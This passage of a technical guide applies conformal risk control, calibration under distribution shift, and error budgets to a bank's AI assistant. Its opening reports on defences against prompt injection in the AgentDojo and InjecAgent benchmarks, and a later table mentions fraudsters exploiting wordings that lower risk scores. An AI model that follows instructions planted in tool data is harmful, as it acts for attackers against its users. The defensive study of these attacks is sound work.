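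They replayed recorded runs of six models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks of planted instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. All six models are well behind today's best. Target arguments were about 12% of all arguments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of target arguments to be violated.

The dilution also appeared in practice. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, violations got through in 10.5% of target arguments under an overall limit of 10%, and in none under separate limits. With GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within the same limit, but every attacked target argument got through.

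Averaged over the six models, separate limits stopped more attacks and also blocked much more harmless activity.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are replaced | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
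| Fixed threshold on each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The table overstates the advantage of separate limits over an overall limit, because the overall limit was 10% and the limits for high-risk roles were 1% or 2%. A fairer comparison gave every method the same 1% limit on target violations. Four versions of a single threshold, including some that gave rare or risky roles more weight, each exceeded the limit on at least one model, with violations as high as 21.2%. Separate limits kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, but only 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks succeeded. The risk score in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

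Small calibration sets probably explain part of the lost work. With 145 to 531 target arguments per model, a 1% limit allows at most four violations, and none with the smallest set. The fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier system called PACT, did nearly as well against attacks while losing far less work. In tests on other models and attacks, however, it stayed within a 2% limit only 61% of the time on average. Fixed thresholds that differed by role stayed within the limit every time, as the calibrated ones did, so separating the roles seems to have mattered more than the conformal calculation.

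The bank should also check the denominator of these violation rates, which includes all target arguments, attacked or not. In the tests, attacks reached 85% to 94% of target arguments. If they reached only 0.5% in deployment, a system with no defence would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating only on attacked arguments when the aim is to limit how often attacks succeed.

### Tiers with too few cases

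Credentials were too rare to have their own limit. The calibration sets contained 0 to 22 of them, so the lowest limit they could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave enough cases for a 1% limit.

A limit of α on the pool doesn't guarantee the same limit for each category in it, because a category that makes up a share p of the pool can still fail at a rate of up to α / p. The published figures for GPT-4o imply that credentials were roughly 3% of the pool, so a 1% limit on the pool would allow about a third of them to be violated. None were, but even the 91 or so credentials from all six models together are only enough to support a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence.

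Suppose the bank also wants its assistant to close accounts, which customers request about 50 times a month, with the same 0.1% tolerance as refunds. It has four options:

- **Pooling:** Closures would be 1.2% of a pool with refunds, so a 0.1% limit on the pool would permit 8.1% of closures to fail, or about four a month.
- **Collecting more cases:** The bank would need 20 months to collect 999 closures and five years to collect 2,995. It would almost certainly have changed the assistant by then.
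- **Human approval:** Staff could approve each closure. Fifty a month is few enough for careful review, and their decisions would provide labels.
- **Not deploying:** If each closure saved $5, as a refund does, automation would save only $250 a month before the cost of review.

On these numbers, the bank should leave closures to staff.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes similar options for services with little traffic. Engineers can monitor several small services as one, but they may then miss the complete failure of one service. They can generate artificial requests, but successful ones can hide errors that real users meet. Artificial closures may also be unsuitable for calibration because they may not be exchangeable with real ones. Google also suggests lowering the objective when a single failure matters little, but closing the wrong account does matter.

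Some methods pool more selectively. The method in *pintervals* (2026), a software package for statistical predictions, groups categories whose scores have similar distributions. The guarantee still covers only the cluster as a whole, and individual categories can deviate from it by an amount that depends on how similar they are to each other. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) instead moves each small group's threshold towards the overall one, and moves it further when the group has fewer cases. This makes the estimate more stable, but it would be a poor choice for closures, which are the rarest and most harmful action and would get nearly the same threshold as everything else.

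### Holding every limit at once

The average guarantee applies to all three tiers without correction, but it gives little assurance that a particular set of thresholds meets all three limits. If the bank calibrated each tier on 999 cases and its scores had no ties, all three true failure rates would be within tolerance only about one time in six.

Calibrating each tier at 95% confidence is much better, but each tier's limit still has a 5% chance of failing. With three independent calibration sets, the chance that at least one limit fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the bank can use the Bonferroni correction again and divide the 5% among the tiers. This works even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

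| Tier (invented example) | Tolerance (α) | Each tier at 5% | Equal shares, 1.67% each | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 5% | 38 failures in 999 | 35 failures in 999 | 32 failures in 999 (share 0.5%) |
| Account answers | 2% | 12 failures in 999 | 10 failures in 999 | 9 failures in 999 (share 0.5%) |
| Refunds | 0.1% | None in 2,995 | None in 4,093 | None in 3,218 (share 4%) |

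If the bank splits the permitted error equally, it needs slightly more labelled refunds than the assistant proposes in a month. If it gives most of the permitted error to refunds, it needs 875 fewer labelled refunds and has to be only a little stricter with answers. The bank must choose the shares before looking at the calibration results, or choose them using separate data. Rahman and colleagues optimised the shares on separate data and found that equal shares did at least as well. However, all their high-risk roles had similar limits, while the bank's tolerances differ by a factor of 50.

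The *Hierarchical* study divides the error among nested groups, such as all questions, one subject, and the hard questions in that subject. It reports a much larger drop in the share of questions answered. With a 10% limit, the share of science questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8%, and the average error rate among its answers fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. Dividing the error accounted for only about 11 of the 37 points. When a narrow group's threshold rejects a question, the method tries it again at the wider group's threshold, and this step caused most of the loss. The bank shouldn't copy that step for refunds, since a refund that failed the strict test could then pass a looser one meant for account answers.

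### Questions sent to the wrong tier

A router has to decide which tier each question belongs to before the assistant can apply that tier's threshold. Suppose the router sends 1% of account questions, or 200 a month, to the general tier. The assistant fails on 2% of the other 19,800, or 396 questions.

| Failure rate of the 200 misrouted questions (invented example) | Total failures | Failure rate of all account questions |
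|---|---|---|
| 5% | 406 | 2.03% |
| 50% | 496 | 2.48% |
| 100% | 596 | 2.98% |

The general tier's 5% limit does not protect the misrouted questions, because they are only 0.7% of that tier's traffic and could all fail without exceeding it. A high failure rate is plausible, since an assistant that treats a question as general may guess instead of looking up the customer's records. The bank would also struggle to notice, because it would count these failures against the general budget of 1,500 while the account tier's reported failure rate stayed at 2%.

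The guarantee therefore applies to the tier the router assigned, even if that tier was wrong. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes the same point about mislabelled data, where calibrating by class gives a guarantee for the recorded class. Mislabelling also weakened the role-based limits that Rahman and colleagues tested, with target violations of 1.9% when 10% of role labels were wrong and 4.5% when 30% were.

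To be safe even if every misrouted question fails, the bank would have to cut the account tier's tolerance to about 1%. It would usually be easier to send questions to the stricter tier when their tier is unclear, and to have reviewers record which tier each sampled question belonged in. The bank doesn't need to rely on the router to identify refunds, because ordinary software can detect when the assistant calls the refund tool.

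### Groups that fare worse within a tier

Dilution can also happen inside a tier. If a tenth of account questions come from customers writing in a second language, their questions could fail up to 20% of the time while the tier as a whole stays within a 2% limit.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tests a small classifier that sorts news articles in 16 languages by topic. For each article, the classifier lists the plausible topics, and the list should include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the overall rate was 90.2%, but it was 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin and 77.5% for Somali. A separate threshold for each language brought every rate to between 89.1% and 91.0%, but raised the share of Somali articles that went to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

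The paper recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, which is reasonable for a 10% tolerance and an average guarantee, but stricter guarantees need more. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to certify at 90% confidence that at most 5% of automatically handled requests were wrong, using three commercial classification services in 51 languages. With 300 labelled examples per language, they could certify a threshold in 63%, 55% and 11% of cases for the three services. When they instead chose a threshold just because it kept errors within 5% on the labelled examples, the error rate on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time.

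Equal error rates also didn't produce equal service. With each language's threshold set to target a 5% error rate, the share of requests the services handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. First translating requests into English narrowed the gap to between 7 and 14 points.

New thresholds can't fix a score that ranks answers badly. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in 16 African languages. To match its own error rate in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Adjusting the confidence scores didn't help, because it didn't change how the answers were ranked. These studies used classification or multiple-choice questions, but written answers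 seem to have the same problem. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in Danish, and especially Icelandic, than in English and German. Differences in how models split words into tokens may inflate that gap.

Group-wise calibration can guarantee a limit for each group that the bank names in advance, can identify and has enough cases for. Adding groups raises the data needed per group only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that every group meets a 2% tolerance, the bank needs at least 149 failure-free cases if there is one group and 263 per group if there are ten. The total rises much more, to 2,630 cases for ten groups, because each group needs its own set.

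Groups often overlap, since a customer can be both elderly and a second-language speaker. Splitting customers by every combination of ten such traits would create 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty. Aldirawi and Guo show that a team can instead calibrate each overlapping group separately and combine the results cautiously. For the bank, this means applying the lowest threshold among a customer's groups, which keeps every group's guarantee but sends more questions to staff. The bank should also include all customers as one group, because limits on overlapping groups don't generally imply a limit across all customers. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to groups defined by unrecorded traits, under additional assumptions.

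No method can usefully promise a limit for every individual without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs that a method making this promise for numerical predictions would have to give ranges of infinite average length. The nearest equivalent for the bank would be sending almost every question to staff. Cherian and colleagues therefore offer guarantees for groups, such as questions from one area of medicine.

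Equalising a statistical guarantee across groups can make outcomes less fair. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which people used lists of possible answers to help them make decisions. Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased unfairness, because groups whose answers were harder to predict needed longer, less helpful lists. The paper recommends equalising the length of the lists instead. The bank should therefore report how many questions it sends to staff in each language, as well as how many answers fail.

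## When the calibration data no longer match the deployment

The bank's thresholds work only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call a change between the two distribution shift. The threshold formula doesn't detect this shift, so the bank has to check for it separately.

### Six ways the match breaks down

| What changes | Example at the bank (invented) | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
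| The kinds of request | Customers ask about a newly launched mortgage | More questions resemble nothing in the calibration set |
| The model or its prompt | The supplier updates the model | A fixed set of test questions gets different answers or risk scores |
| The evidence | The bank rewrites its fee schedule | Answers rely on documents that someone edited after calibration |
| The season | Tax time brings questions about interest statements | The mix of topics drifts, as it did a year earlier |
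| Users who adapt or attack | Fraudsters share a wording that gets refunds through | Near-identical requests, repeated attempts, or scores bunched just below the threshold |
| The threshold itself | Customers learn to split up questions that would go to staff | The mix of requests changes soon after the threshold does |

Most of these signs are easy to monitor because they need no labels, but they can mislead. For example, a surge of tax questions does no harm if the assistant answers them well. Conversely, a new model may give its wrong answers the same low risk scores that the old model gave its right answers, and monitoring the incoming questions would not reveal the change.

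After deployment, the mix of requests can change, and so can how often the assistant fails on a given kind of request. Unlabelled traffic can reveal a change in the mix, which is called covariate shift, but reliably detecting a change in the failure rate requires somebody to check the answers.

### How much a shift can raise the failure rate

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If P describes the calibration cases and Q the new ones, then

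d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 50% of the calibration questions were about fees, 30% about transfers and 20% about disputed payments, and the shares are now 45%, 30% and 25%. If the mix of questions within each topic hasn't changed, the distance is 0.05, because the probability of a dispute question has risen by five percentage points and no event's probability has changed by more.

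"The assistant releases a failure" is also an event. At any fixed threshold, its probability can therefore rise by at most d. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the average, over all levels t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of those probabilities rises by at most d, so their average does too. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the same result for any bounded loss. Conformal risk control kept the old expected risk at or below α, so

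new risk ≤ α + d

As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, this limit is still only an average over calibration sets.

| Tier (invented example) | Tolerance (α) | Limit if d = 0.05 | Increase | Monthly failures at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 5% | 10% | 2 times | 3,000 |
| Account answers | 2% | 7% | 3.5 times | 1,400 |
| Refunds | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 times | 204 |

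The same shift can double failures in the loosest tier and multiply them by 51 in the strictest. These are worst cases, and many shifts do less harm or lower the failure rate. But an attack could come close to the worst case for refunds. If 5% of refund requests came from fraudsters who had found a wording that always got a low risk score, they would add 200 bad refunds a month. To be sure that a shift would at most double the refund failure rate, the bank would need to know that d was no more than 0.001.

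A bank can rarely know the distance d between its calibration data and its current traffic. Unlabelled traffic gives only a minimum for it. If the topic mix has moved by five points, d is at least 0.05, but it could be much larger because of changes that the topics don't capture. The distance between two months of raw text may also be large for harmless reasons, such as customers mentioning different dates. Only the change in losses matters, and for a yes-or-no loss at one threshold, that is the change in the failure rate. Measuring it takes new labels, and a bank that has those can estimate the failure rate directly. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a reason to recalibrate, and as useful in itself only when somebody knows the distance or has a tight limit on it.

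### Reweighting for a new mix of requests

If only the mix of requests has changed, the bank can correct for it without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of request x now / probability of request x at calibration

Angelopoulos and colleagues extended this to conformal risk control. For a new request x, the bank would use the largest threshold at which

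(sum of w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ + w(x)) / (sum of w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α

Suppose 900 of the bank's 999 calibration questions were routine and 99 were about disputes, and disputes have since grown from 10% of questions to 30%. A routine case now has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a dispute has a weight of 3. At the old threshold of 0.40, suppose 12 of the 19 released failures were routine and seven were disputes. For a new dispute, the formula gives

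(12 × 0.78 + 7 × 3 + 3) / 1,000 = 3.3%

The threshold is too high. At 0.30, with nine routine failures and three disputes, the result is 1.9%, which passes.

The expected loss under the new mix is then at most α, provided the ratios are right and the assistant still fails equally often on each kind of request. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues on aerofoil noise measurements, ordinary conformal prediction was meant to be right 90% of the time but was right 82.2% of the time after an artificial shift. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact ratios because they had created the shift themselves, but a bank would have to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones.

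Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases count heavily. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the bank, this is about 690 instead of 999. Weighting can't help with mortgage questions if the calibration set has none. It also can't correct for a new model, which changes the failures and not just the mix. A change in the share of disputes wouldn't matter if disputes had their own threshold, as the tiers do.

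### Giving recent cases more weight

Sometimes a team expects gradual drift but can't describe it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights that the team fixes before seeing the data. A natural choice makes each case count slightly less than the one after it:

wᵢ = ρ^(age of case i), with ρ a little below 1

Farinhas and colleagues apply this to conformal risk control. The team uses the largest threshold at which

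(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ + 1) / (sum of wᵢ + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is at most

α + (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ + 1)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if case i and the new case swapped places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. If nothing has shifted, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns. A mistaken likelihood ratio, by contrast, can break the guarantee even when nothing has changed.

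Suppose the distance from today's cases grows steadily with age and reaches 0.05 for the oldest of 999 cases. With equal weights, the formula allows the failure rate to exceed the tolerance by up to 5 percentage points. With ρ = 0.99, the value Farinhas and colleagues used in a simulation, this falls to about 1 point, but the weights add up to only 99. With a 2% tolerance, the released failures could then have a total weight of at most 1, and the guarantee would still be only 3%. To guarantee 2%, the bank would have to set the tolerance at about 1%, and then no calibration failure could be released, however old.

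Refunds can't use these weights. With ρ = 0.99, the lowest tolerance the formula can support is 1%, however many cases the bank labels. A 0.1% tolerance requires ρ above 0.999, so a case would have to keep at least half its weight after the bank had labelled about 700 more.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on electricity use in Australia. Coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. They also say the guarantee is meaningless if the distances are large. After a sudden change, such as a new model, all the old cases are equally out of date, and no pattern of decaying weights will make them relevant.

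### Adjusting the threshold as failures come in

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to describe the shift. Their method keeps a working tolerance, αₜ, and changes it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ)

Here α is the fixed target, errorₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. After each update, the system recomputes its threshold from the new working tolerance. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With that step size and a target of 2%, a failure lowers the working tolerance by 0.49 percentage points and any other outcome raises it by 0.01 percentage points.

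| Case (invented example) | Working tolerance before | Outcome | Working tolerance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | Sound answer | 2.01% |
| 2 | 2.01% | Failure | 1.52% |
| 3 | 1.52% | Failure | 1.03% |
| 4 | 1.03% | Failure | 0.54% |
| 5 | 0.54% | Failure | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0.05% | Sent to staff | 0.06% |

With 999 calibration cases, no threshold can support a tolerance below 0.1%, so after the fourth failure the assistant sends every question to staff. Each question sent to staff counts as a success, and after five of them the working tolerance is back at 0.1%. With a larger γ, the threshold would adjust faster, but it would also swing more when nothing was wrong.

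Gibbs and Candès prove that over T cases, the observed failure rate differs from α by at most

(the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁, plus γ) / (γ × T)

For a month of 20,000 account questions, that is about 1 percentage point. The bank can get a tighter upper limit by adding up the updates. If F is the number of failures, the working tolerance ends at α₁ + γ × (αT − F). It can't fall below −γ, because the assistant releases nothing once the tolerance is below zero. Therefore

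F ≤ αT + (α₁ + γ) / γ = 400 + 5 = 405

This limit holds for any sequence of cases, even one an attacker chose, provided the bank learns whether each answer failed before the assistant releases the next one. In practice, reviewers check only a sample of answers, and they do it later. The limit then covers only the sampled answers, and many bad answers may go out before the threshold moves.

Even with instant labels, the limit applies to the whole period, not to each week. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream. Suppose the assistant answers 5,000 account questions a week and fails on 0.5% of them for three weeks. That makes 75 failures, when its 2% target allows 300, so the working tolerance climbs to about 114%. In the fourth week, an error in the fee table causes 325 failures, a rate of 6.5%.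 The month's total is 400 failures in 20,000 questions, so the bank has met its target exactly. But in its calibration sample, any working tolerance of 5.1% or more releases every answer, and the tolerance would stay above that level for about 97% of the bad week.

The bank can prevent this by capping the working tolerance at 2%. The limit of 405 still holds, and the same calculation now applies to any stretch of cases, so no week of 5,000 questions could have more than 105 failures. However, the assistant would send more questions to staff whenever failures cluster by chance.

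Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method by predicting the volatility of share prices. They measured success over windows of 500 trading days, which are too long to reveal a bad week. By that measure, the method stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed method fell well short for some shares.

With a target failure rate of 0.1%, it takes 999 cases without a failure to offset one bad refund. The update would therefore stop the assistant from issuing refunds for about a week after each mistake.

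### When the model fails far too often

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one kind of data and tested them on another. Some transfers went from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and others from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released outputs. Fixed thresholds exceeded it in 14 of 16 transfers, and adaptive thresholds did too, at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The few runs that met the target released almost no outputs.

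On the new data, the models' failure rates without abstaining were between 40% and 84%. Even with a perfect risk score, they would have had to withhold between 33% and 82% of their outputs to meet the target, according to the formula for the minimum share a model must decline. An adaptive threshold changes which outputs are released, but it can't make the model more accurate or the score better at ranking.

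The update also controls the wrong quantity for this purpose. It counts withheld outputs as successes, so it moves marginal risk towards 10% and leaves selective risk higher. At 10% marginal risk, if the system released a fifth of its outputs, half of those would be wrong. A different step size would change only how quickly marginal risk approached 10%.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the paper's threshold update appears to have the wrong sign. Kotte's system releases outputs whose confidence is at or above the threshold, yet the printed formula lowers the threshold after a failure, which releases more. The results fit this reading. In the move from news to social media, the system withheld only 1% of the smallest model's outputs, although 53% of the rest were wrong. Across all the transfers, larger steps led to less withholding. With a correct update,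 the system would have withheld most of the smallest model's outputs in that move but still missed the selective target, for the reasons above.

Adaptation did better when the shift was gradual. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and tested on the later part, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while adaptive thresholds missed it in only 1. When Kotte made hard examples up to three times as common, the share of configurations that missed the target rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with adaptive ones. These figures come from an earlier run and are hard to reconcile with the printed formula, so the code may have been different then.

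Kotte also proves that if a system receives labels only for the outputs it releases, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee selective risk under every possible shift. After a shift, the first outputs go out before anyone knows how well the model is performing. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. The bank could collect such labels with little extra work, because staff already answer the questions the assistant passes on and could also mark whether its draft would have been right.

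### Recalibrating on fresh labels

Recalibrating with the usual formula on new labels from the changed deployment restores the original guarantee, whatever caused the shift, as long as the deployment then stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that targeted recalibration can restore its method's guarantees after a prompt change.

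For refunds at 95% confidence, the bank needs to label 2,995 new proposals, about three weeks' worth. Until then, staff would have to approve every refund the assistant drafts. If the supplier updated the model every month, the assistant would issue refunds on its own for about one week in four.

Predictable shifts allow some preparation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) calibrated one threshold on ordinary data and another on data chosen to imitate a shift. Always using the stricter threshold led to the fewest violations, and choosing between the two according to detected drift added little benefit. The paper describes this as a post hoc finding that should be tested on other shifts. The bank could likewise calibrate once in an ordinary month and once at tax time, then use the lower threshold all year.

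Recalibration is harder when the threshold changes which cases arrive, because the new labels describe customers' behaviour under the old threshold. Standard reweighting doesn't solve this because, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains, it assumes that the new mix of cases doesn't depend on the calibration data. Here, those data determine the threshold, which affects the mix.

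Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from the safest setting and loosen it in steps, collecting new labels after each one. In the bank's terms, each step goes to the highest threshold at which

observed failure rate + margin for sampling error + τ × (increase in threshold) ≤ α

The last term allows for customers' reactions. If τ is larger than the true effect of the threshold on losses, every threshold along the way stays within the tolerance, with the chosen level of confidence. That effect is usually unknown, so the team has to make a cautious guess. If raising the threshold by 0.1 might add half a percentage point to the failure rate, the bank could take a step of that size only if the first two terms came to 1.5% or less. The method also needs a new labelled set for every step, which is practical for account answers but hardly so for refunds.

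### Changes that should void a threshold

Some changes are serious enough that the bank should stop using a threshold immediately, without waiting for failures to appear:

- **A different system:** a new model version, prompt, tool, search system or risk score. Chen and colleagues' mismatched calibration data showed what can happen when only the model changes.
- **A different standard:** a new definition of failure, or a wholesale replacement of the designated evidence. The old labels no longer answer the right question.
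- **A kind of case that calibration didn't include:** a new product, language or group of customers. If software can recognise these cases reliably, the bank can send them to staff and keep the threshold for everything else.
- **A successful attack:** once someone has found failures that score below the threshold, others can repeat them.

This rule will sometimes withdraw a threshold that still works. For example, the *Hierarchical* study found that its method held up when the researchers compressed the model to save memory. But they knew this only because they had labelled answers from the compressed model.

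If the mix of topics changes moderately, the bank needn't discard its threshold for general or account answers. It can reweight the calibration data, or lower the threshold while reviewers label a new sample. Refunds need a stricter rule, because a rise of 0.1 percentage points would double their failure rate, and unlabelled signals couldn't rule out a rise that small. The bank should suspend automatic refunds if any sign in the first table appears. It should also set the refund threshold to expire after a fixed period, even if nothing seems to have changed.

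After voiding a threshold, the bank can send every case in that tier to staff. If the cause was a new model or prompt and the traffic has not changed, the bank can instead restore the old version and its threshold. That works only if the supplier keeps old versions available and announces its updates, so the bank should get both commitments into the contract before calibrating.

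## Spending and monitoring the budget in production

To enforce a budget of 400 wrong account answers a month, the bank needs a period, a way to count failures, and a written policy for what to do as they add up.

### What happens as the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's rules for an example online game. The game may fail on up to 0.1% of requests over four weeks. Once it exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game is back within its objective. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review with at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the failure count.

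The software company GitLab publishes the error budget policy it uses, *Engineering Error Budgets*, which allows failures for 0.05% of a 28-day period, or about 20 minutes. A team that exceeds this has to put reliability ahead of new features, and may face further restrictions after three months over budget. GitLab grants temporary exceptions, each with a business reason and a review date. It relaxed one team's target to 99.79%, which allowed about 85 minutes of failures.

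Both companies count failures over the most recent four weeks. If the bank instead reset its count on the first of each month, it could have 390 failures in the last week of March and another 390 in the first week of April without exceeding either month's budget.

These policies mainly govern how engineers spend their time, which isn't enough for the bank. A freeze on releases won't help if the failures come from an outdated fee table or a new kind of question. Thurgood also lets a team keep releasing new features if another team's service caused the outage and that team has frozen its own releases. This is fair to the engineers, but a wrong balance harms a customer just as much when the model's supplier is at fault. The bank's policy should therefore change what reaches customers, whatever caused the failures.

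The bank could escalate its response in steps, like a team that Google Cloud describes. That team's policy starts with an automatic alert, then brings in the developers, and blocks releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause.

| Budget used in the last 30 days (invented example) | Account answers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No action | Staff investigate the failure within a day |
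| 75% | Freeze changes and lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 | Staff approve every refund above $100 |
| 100% | Restore the previous version, or send every question to staff | Stop automatic refunds |

The account tier starts at a threshold of 0.30, which met the 2% tolerance with 95% confidence. At that threshold, an average month uses about 65% of the budget, so the bank shouldn't routinely reach the 75% step. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would send about 100 more questions a day to staff. The bank can lower the threshold without recalibrating, but raising it above its calibrated value because budget is left over would void the guarantee.

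The refund rules are stricter than they look. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the bank would reach four failures and stop automatic refunds in about 57% of 30-day periods. To keep that share below 5%, the true failure rate would have to be about 0.03%.

### Burn-rate alerts

A monthly count is slow to reveal a sudden fault, so Google's engineers also watch the burn rate:

burn rate = observed failure rate / tolerance

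At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period, and at 2 it lasts half as long. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so at a burn rate of 1 each hour uses 1/720 of the budget. Using 2% of it in one hour therefore takes a burn rate of

0.02 × 720 = 14.4

Google suggests calling an engineer at once when this happens, or when the service uses 5% of its budget in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, someone can look at the problem the next working day. Each alert can also check a window one-twelfth as long, so it stops soon after the fault ends.

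Google's example service has a tolerance of 0.1%, and its one-hour alert fires when the failure rate reaches 14.4 times that, or 1.44% of requests. With the looser tolerances common for AI, the same multiple means the alert fires only when a very large share of requests fail.

| Budget used | Burn rate | General answers (5%) | Account answers (2%) | Refunds (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | 72% must fail | 28.8% | 1.44% |
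| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | 30% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The one-hour alert can never fire if the tolerance is above 1/14.4, or about 6.9%, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. Google points out that a complete outage of a service with a 90% target uses only 1.4% of its budget in an hour.

If the failure rate for account answers doubles to 4%, the budget will be gone in 15 days, but neither urgent alert will normally fire. The three-day alert will, but it would also fire about half the time at exactly 2%. Raising its threshold to a burn rate of 1.5 would work much better. At 2%, the bank would expect 40 failures in 2,000 questions, and the alert would fire at 60. It would catch a doubling about 99% of the time and give a false alarm in about 0.2% of three-day windows. These figures assume the bank knows about every failure.

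Refunds are too rare for hourly alerts. The assistant issues five or six an hour, so a single bad one makes the hourly failure rate about 18% and the burn rate about 180. Google gives a similar example of a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (Google's text lists the burn rate as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100.) One bad refund uses a quarter of the bank's budget, which is over Thurgood's 20% threshold, so the bank should investigate each one as an incident.

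Monthly counts don't reveal much about refunds either. Suppose the bank raised an alarm whenever it counted nine or more bad refunds in a month. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would get a false alarm in about 2% of months. But if the rate doubled, the bank would detect it in only 41% of months, even if it knew about every failure.

### Auditing a sample

Ordinary software logs many of its failures automatically. GitLab, for example, logs and counts web requests that return a server error and background jobs that crash. But as Grafana Labs points out, an agent's reply can arrive in 800 milliseconds, cost almost nothing, produce no errors and still be wrong. The bank learns that such an answer was a failure only if someone checks it, so it has to estimate its burn rate by checking the answers to a random sample of questions.

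Suppose reviewers label 500 account questions. The bank would expect 10 failures at a failure rate of 2% and 20 at 4%. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more failures, it has a 4.7% chance of a false alarm when the rate is 2% and an 85% chance of catching a doubling to 4%.

Auditing 5% of the 20,000 monthly questions produces 1,000 labels a month, so collecting 500 takes 15 days. A doubled failure rate also uses up the whole budget in 15 days, so the bank would find out just as the budget ran out. Auditing 10% would halve the wait but require another 1,000 labels a month.

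Slow labels make this worse. At a failure rate of 4%, the assistant gives about 27 bad answers a day. If reviewers take five days to return labels, it gives another 133 in that time, which is a third of the budget. The bank also shouldn't judge the assistant by the first labels to come back, because those are probably the easy cases. These figures assume accurate reviewers. If a model does the labelling, the bank has to correct for the model's errors.

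### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 4.7% applies to a bank that waits for all 500 labels and checks once. A bank that is worried about its customers will want to check every day and act as soon as the number seems high, which makes a false alarm more likely. Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers apply a 5% test repeatedly as data accumulate.

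| Number of checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 100% |

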